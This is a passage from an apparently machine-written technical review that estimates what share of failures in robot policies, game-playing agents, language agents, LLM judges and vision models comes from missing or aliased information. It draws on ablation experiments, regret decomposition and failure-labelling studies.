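The set of failures should be complete, such as every failed attempt by one agent on one set of tasks, because examples picked to illustrate aliasing can't give a rate. We then restore the missing distinction, keep everything else the same, and count how many failures disappear.

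When failures have several causes, we also need a rule for dividing them among the causes. Suppose a robot fails 100 times. Better information alone would fix 30 of these failures, and a better grip alone would fix 20. Another 40 need both, and 10 would remain whatever we did. The share due to missing information can then correctly be given as 30%, 70% or 50%. It is 30% if we restore the information first, because information alone fixes 30 failures. It is 70% if we improve the grip first, because 70 failures need better information, with or without a better grip. The Shapley value, which averages a factor's effect over every order in which we could add the factors, gives 50%.

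The Shapley value also depends on which factors we include. Kumar and colleagues calculated it for a judge that looked for errors in 166 answers. With three factors (the question, the source and a list of requirements), the source raised the share of errors found by 32.2 percentage points. When they added a fourth factor, the choice between a language model and a simpler checker, the source's contribution fell to 10.5 points. Without a source, the simpler checker calls every claim unsupported, so it finds every error but also flags many correct claims.

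Many studies label each failure from a record of what happened, without restoring the missing information. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) did both in *Aegis*. They attributed 10 of GPT-4.1's 11 failures on medical-record tasks to not finding the information it needed. Often a tool had returned only part of a patient's records, and the agent didn't realise there were more. They then changed the tools to make such gaps visible, and all ten of these failures disappeared. But the total fell only from 11 to 5, because agents that retrieved more data sometimes ran out of tokens. The labels therefore attributed 91% of the failures to missing information, but restoring it reduced failures by only 55%. These numbers are small, and the researchers had designed the changes using the same tasks.

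### Tests built to contain aliasing

When experimenters withhold information, the number of failures this causes depends largely on how much they withhold. Kumar and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the same questions with all, a random half or none of the text that contained the answers. It was right 92.6% of the time with all the text, 78.0% with half, and 31.6% with none. Restoring the full text therefore removes 89% of the failures if the model had none of it, but 66% if it had half.

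The same problem affects AliasBench, where Lian and colleagues chose moments that look alike but need different actions, and where recent images raised a robot's success rate from 9.0% to 45.8%. They also tested the policy on three benchmarks that nobody had built around aliasing:

| Benchmark | Success with current image only | Success with recent images | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
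| SimplerEnv | 65.3% | 72.9% | 22% |
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 57.0% | 18% |
| LIBERO | 96.5% | 98.6% | 60% |

The share for LIBERO is the largest, but it is only 2.1 attempts in 100, and two separately trained policies could differ by that much for other reasons. The SimplerEnv figure is the most useful because Lian and colleagues ran a control there. When they added the same image encoder but gave it only the current image, success was 64.8%, so the gain came from the earlier images rather than the larger network.

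Even the 22% is a net figure. Giving the robot recent images raised its success at stacking blocks from 18.8% to 54.2%, but made it worse at putting a spoon on a towel. The images must therefore have fixed more failures than the average suggests, while causing some new ones.

### Recognition regret and decision regret

Instead of counting failures, we can divide an agent's lost reward between the parts of the agent. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat an agent as an encoder ρ₀, which turns images into a representation, and a decision policy π₀, which turns the representation into actions. Let V(ρ, π) be the expected return of an encoder and a decision policy together, and let V* be the highest value that any such combination can reach. Then

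recognition regret = V* − max_π V(ρ₀, π),

decision regret = max_π V(ρ₀, π) − V(ρ₀, π₀).

Recognition regret is the loss that would remain if the agent made the best possible use of its representation. Decision regret is the rest.

In their worked example, an agent moves along a row of three states, and only the last gives a reward. The best agent earns a discounted total of 4.26. If the encoder reports a random state 10% of the time, the best decision policy earns only 3.99, so recognition regret is 0.27. If the decision policy also acts at random 10% of the time, the total falls to 3.68, so decision regret is 0.31.

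Neither regret includes losses from aliasing in the input, because V* is the best that any agent could do with the same images. The robot that can't tell which boxes contain glass has no regret of either kind if it handles every box roughly, although it still breaks one in a thousand. To include this loss, we would add a third term that subtracts V* from the value an agent could achieve if it knew the true state.

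Hüyük and colleagues used the two regrets to study agents that did well in training but badly in a changed environment. They froze the encoder and retrained only the decision policy in the new environment, and the resulting improvement is the decision regret. The remaining gap between this agent and one trained entirely in the new environment is the recognition regret.

In the maze, the agent had to fetch a key and open a door to reach its goal. During training, the colour of the key and door showed where the door was: red for north, green for centre and blue for south. In the test, both were always grey. In Pong, a counter showed how much time had passed. The training game always went the same way, so an agent could learn to play by the counter alone. The test changed the starting position but not the counter.

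The researchers hid parts of the image from some agents. The table gives the regrets on a scale where the total is at most 1.

| Test | What the agent could see | Recognition regret | Decision regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Everything | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| Maze | Colour, but not which door was real | 0.607 | 0.230 |
| Maze | Everything except colour | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Pong | Everything | 0.003 | 0.652 |
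| Pong | Only the counter | 0.737 | 0.217 |

The agents that saw everything had *over-specific* representations, which kept what mattered but also included irrelevant details. This led to splitting in the maze, where the agent gave the grey door a different representation from a coloured door in the same place, and its decision policy had not learned how to act on it. The agent that could rely only on colour had an *under-specific* representation, which left out the position of the door, so it merged mazes that needed different routes.

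For the agents that saw everything, recognition regret made up 29% of the loss in the maze and less than 1% in Pong. The maze figure is very uncertain, because the spread of recognition regret (0.388) was larger than its average. We can't estimate how common merging is from the under-specific agents, because the researchers forced them to rely on a misleading cue.

Decision regret also covers more than distinctions lost in use, because it includes both splitting and poor decisions in situations that the agent distinguishes perfectly well. If retraining fails to find the best decision policy, the shortfall counts as recognition regret, which then overstates what the encoder lost.

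Reducing one kind of regret can increase the other. When Hüyük and colleagues shrank the maze agent's representation from 64 channels, decision regret fell because it had less room for irrelevant detail. But the encoder tended to keep the colour and drop the door's position, so recognition regret rose and total regret didn't improve.

### How much of a blind judge's error comes from the missing document

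The comparison of judges with and without a source document allows a more direct calculation. On the 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, the best blind judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.587 and the worst informed judge had 0.775. Their balanced errors are therefore 0.413 and 0.225, and the share that disappears is

(0.413 − 0.225) / 0.413 = 0.188 / 0.413 ≈ 45.5%.

This pairing was chosen to give the lowest estimate of the missing document's share of the error. Pairing the worst blind judge with the best informed one gives the highest, (0.795 − 0.565) / 0.435 ≈ 53%. Comparing any one of the three judges with and without the document must give a share between these two figures. The missing document thus accounts for about half of the blind judges' error on these claims.

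The share of mistakes that the document removes depends on the mix of claims. Half of the claims in this sample were supported. Kumar and colleagues report that the document cut false alarms on supported claims from 43% to 15%, a 65% reduction. Combined with the balanced accuracies, this implies that it removed only about 24–41% of the missed errors. If nearly all the claims in a real application were supported, most mistakes would be false alarms, and the document would remove close to 65% of all mistakes.

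The figure also changes with the task. The same calculation gives a net 58% for question answering in HaluEval, another of their datasets, but 6% for dialogue and 4% for summaries of long documents. In a separate test with 562 marked errors, a judge found 173 errors with the source that it had missed without the source, but it also missed 25 that it had found before. These counts use the more lenient of the two scoring methods.

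These figures don't measure the share of errors that aliasing causes in judges in use. Many judges that check answers against retrieved passages already receive those passages, so supplying them wouldn't remove any errors. Other judges lack the system prompt or tool results, and we don't know how many of their errors this causes. The remaining 55% of error may also include aliasing, since a judge can receive a document and still fail to use it.

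### What studies of failed agents report

Song and colleagues labelled 142 failures by language agents in five kinds of work, including airline bookings and file management, and identified the first step that went wrong in each. The agent had not found the information it needed, or had lost track of where it was (for instance, which folder it was in), in 30% of the failures by GPT-4.1, 27% by GPT-4.1 mini and 29% by o3.

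In some of the other failures, agents may have missed distinctions while carrying out the task. Airline agents made booking changes that the rules prohibited and refused changes that were allowed, although the same models applied the rules correctly when researchers presented the rules on their own. The 27–30% therefore leaves out cases where the agent had the information but treated a changeable booking like an unchangeable one.

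*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases more clearly, with one category for information that dropped out of the model's context and another for instructions that were still there but that the model ignored. Together with false assumptions, these two categories made up 27.5% of failures in a collection of more than 3,100 attempts. The rest were planning errors, misread instructions, unnoticed changes in the environment and accumulated mistakes. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) makes a similar distinction between lost information and ignored instructions.

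A language model assigned these labels. On 40 failures, its agreement with a human expert was 0.84, while two human experts' agreement with each other was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A failure could belong to several categories, but the two shares add to exactly 100%, so it is unclear how the researchers counted failures with more than one cause.

Studies of vision models attribute much larger shares to perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy, such as whether a car would fit between two others. People scored 93.1%, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. The paper attributed 53% of 8,573 wrong answers by 24 models to misreading something visible, 41% to missing something the scene implied, and 5% to faulty reasoning.

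Claude Opus 5 chose these labels from the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, which often aren't enough to determine why the model failed. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrongly answered that a diver could see a fish behind him. It may have incorrectly represented which way the diver was facing, or it may have represented this correctly but not used it to answer.

Guo and colleagues also let some models crop and zoom in on the images. Almost every kind of perception or inference failure became 19–37% less common. The exception was mistaking objects that overlap in the picture for objects that line up in space, which only fell from 102 cases to 101. Zooming in on a flat image adds little information about depth. However, some of these models also did far more reasoning, so cropping and zooming may not explain all of the other improvements.

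A perception error in a failed attempt may not have caused the failure. *Do You See Me* (2025) found perception errors in 29.0% of the responses in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached the correct answer. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes 51.3% of a small vision model's errors on mathematics problems with images to perception, but some of those errors may have had other causes.

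In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o visual puzzles from Mini-ARC, in which it had to work out a rule from examples, and labelled each failure by its earliest error. That error was in perception in 39 of 44 failures (89%). To check their labels, they had GPT-4o describe each image in words before it tried the puzzle. This raised its success rate from 8.05% to 20.13%, eliminating only 13% of the failures.

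The descriptions were a weak remedy, since 24 of 37 failures sampled from the new attempts still began with a perception error. Descriptions by GPT-4o helped much more on another set of puzzles. An older model, LLaVA-1.5, solved 22.0% of these puzzles alone and 82.5% with the descriptions. This removed 78% of its failures, close to the 84% that had been labeled as perception errors. GPT-4o described each image separately, so its descriptions couldn't reveal the rule that connected the images.

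Labels for robot failures often combine several causes. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) uses "state mismatch" for misperception, misunderstanding of the task and errors in the policy's internal state. In *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026), manipulation and perception were the largest categories among 231 failures, but a gripper closing on the wrong object could be counted under either.

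*Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) describes a general vision-language model that controlled a robot in tasks requiring memory and succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts. The researchers sorted the 63 failures by what the robot did rather than by cause. In 25 of them, the robot declared the task complete too early. Another 23 happened when it had to press a button to stop a moving cube on a target at a particular crossing. The researchers didn't check whether the model had counted the crossings correctly, so it may have lost count.

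### The best available figures

In the table, a figure is a lower bound if the true share is probably at least that large, and an upper bound if the true share is probably no larger.

| System | Best available figure | What it measures | Direction of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot policies | 22% of failures on SimplerEnv (Lian and colleagues) | Net reduction after adding recent images | From below, because the policy may not use the images fully and they cause some new failures |
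| Game-playing agents | 29% of lost reward in a maze, under 1% in Pong (Hüyük and colleagues) | Recognition regret after a change in the environment | From above for loss in the representation; excludes loss at the input and in use |
| Language agents | 27–30% of failures (Song and colleagues) | Labels for missing information or lost state | Neither: some failures have further causes, and the labels leave out information the agent had but ignored |
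| Reward models | No estimate | — | — |
| Judges without the source | 45.5% of balanced error on LLM-AggreFact (Kumar and colleagues) | Reduction after adding the document | From below, for these claims only |
| Judges with the source | No estimate | — | — |

These percentages aren't comparable because they refer to different kinds of loss. None comes from a representative sample of failures in deployment.

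The closest evidence for reward models is that removing the question reduces the benefit some of them provide. This measures how much a reward model relies on the question, but not how many of its wrong scores come from treating a good answer and a bad one as the same.

Researchers could estimate how often a reward model's failures come from aliasing by first collecting cases where it prefers the worse of two outputs. Raters would then judge the training comparisons again with the full logs, sources or test results, and the researchers would retrain the model on the new choices. Some errors might disappear simply because the ratings are new, so the researchers would also retrain a second model on fresh ratings made without the extra material. They would then count how many more errors disappeared in the first model than in the second to estimate how many came from what the raters couldn't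 see.
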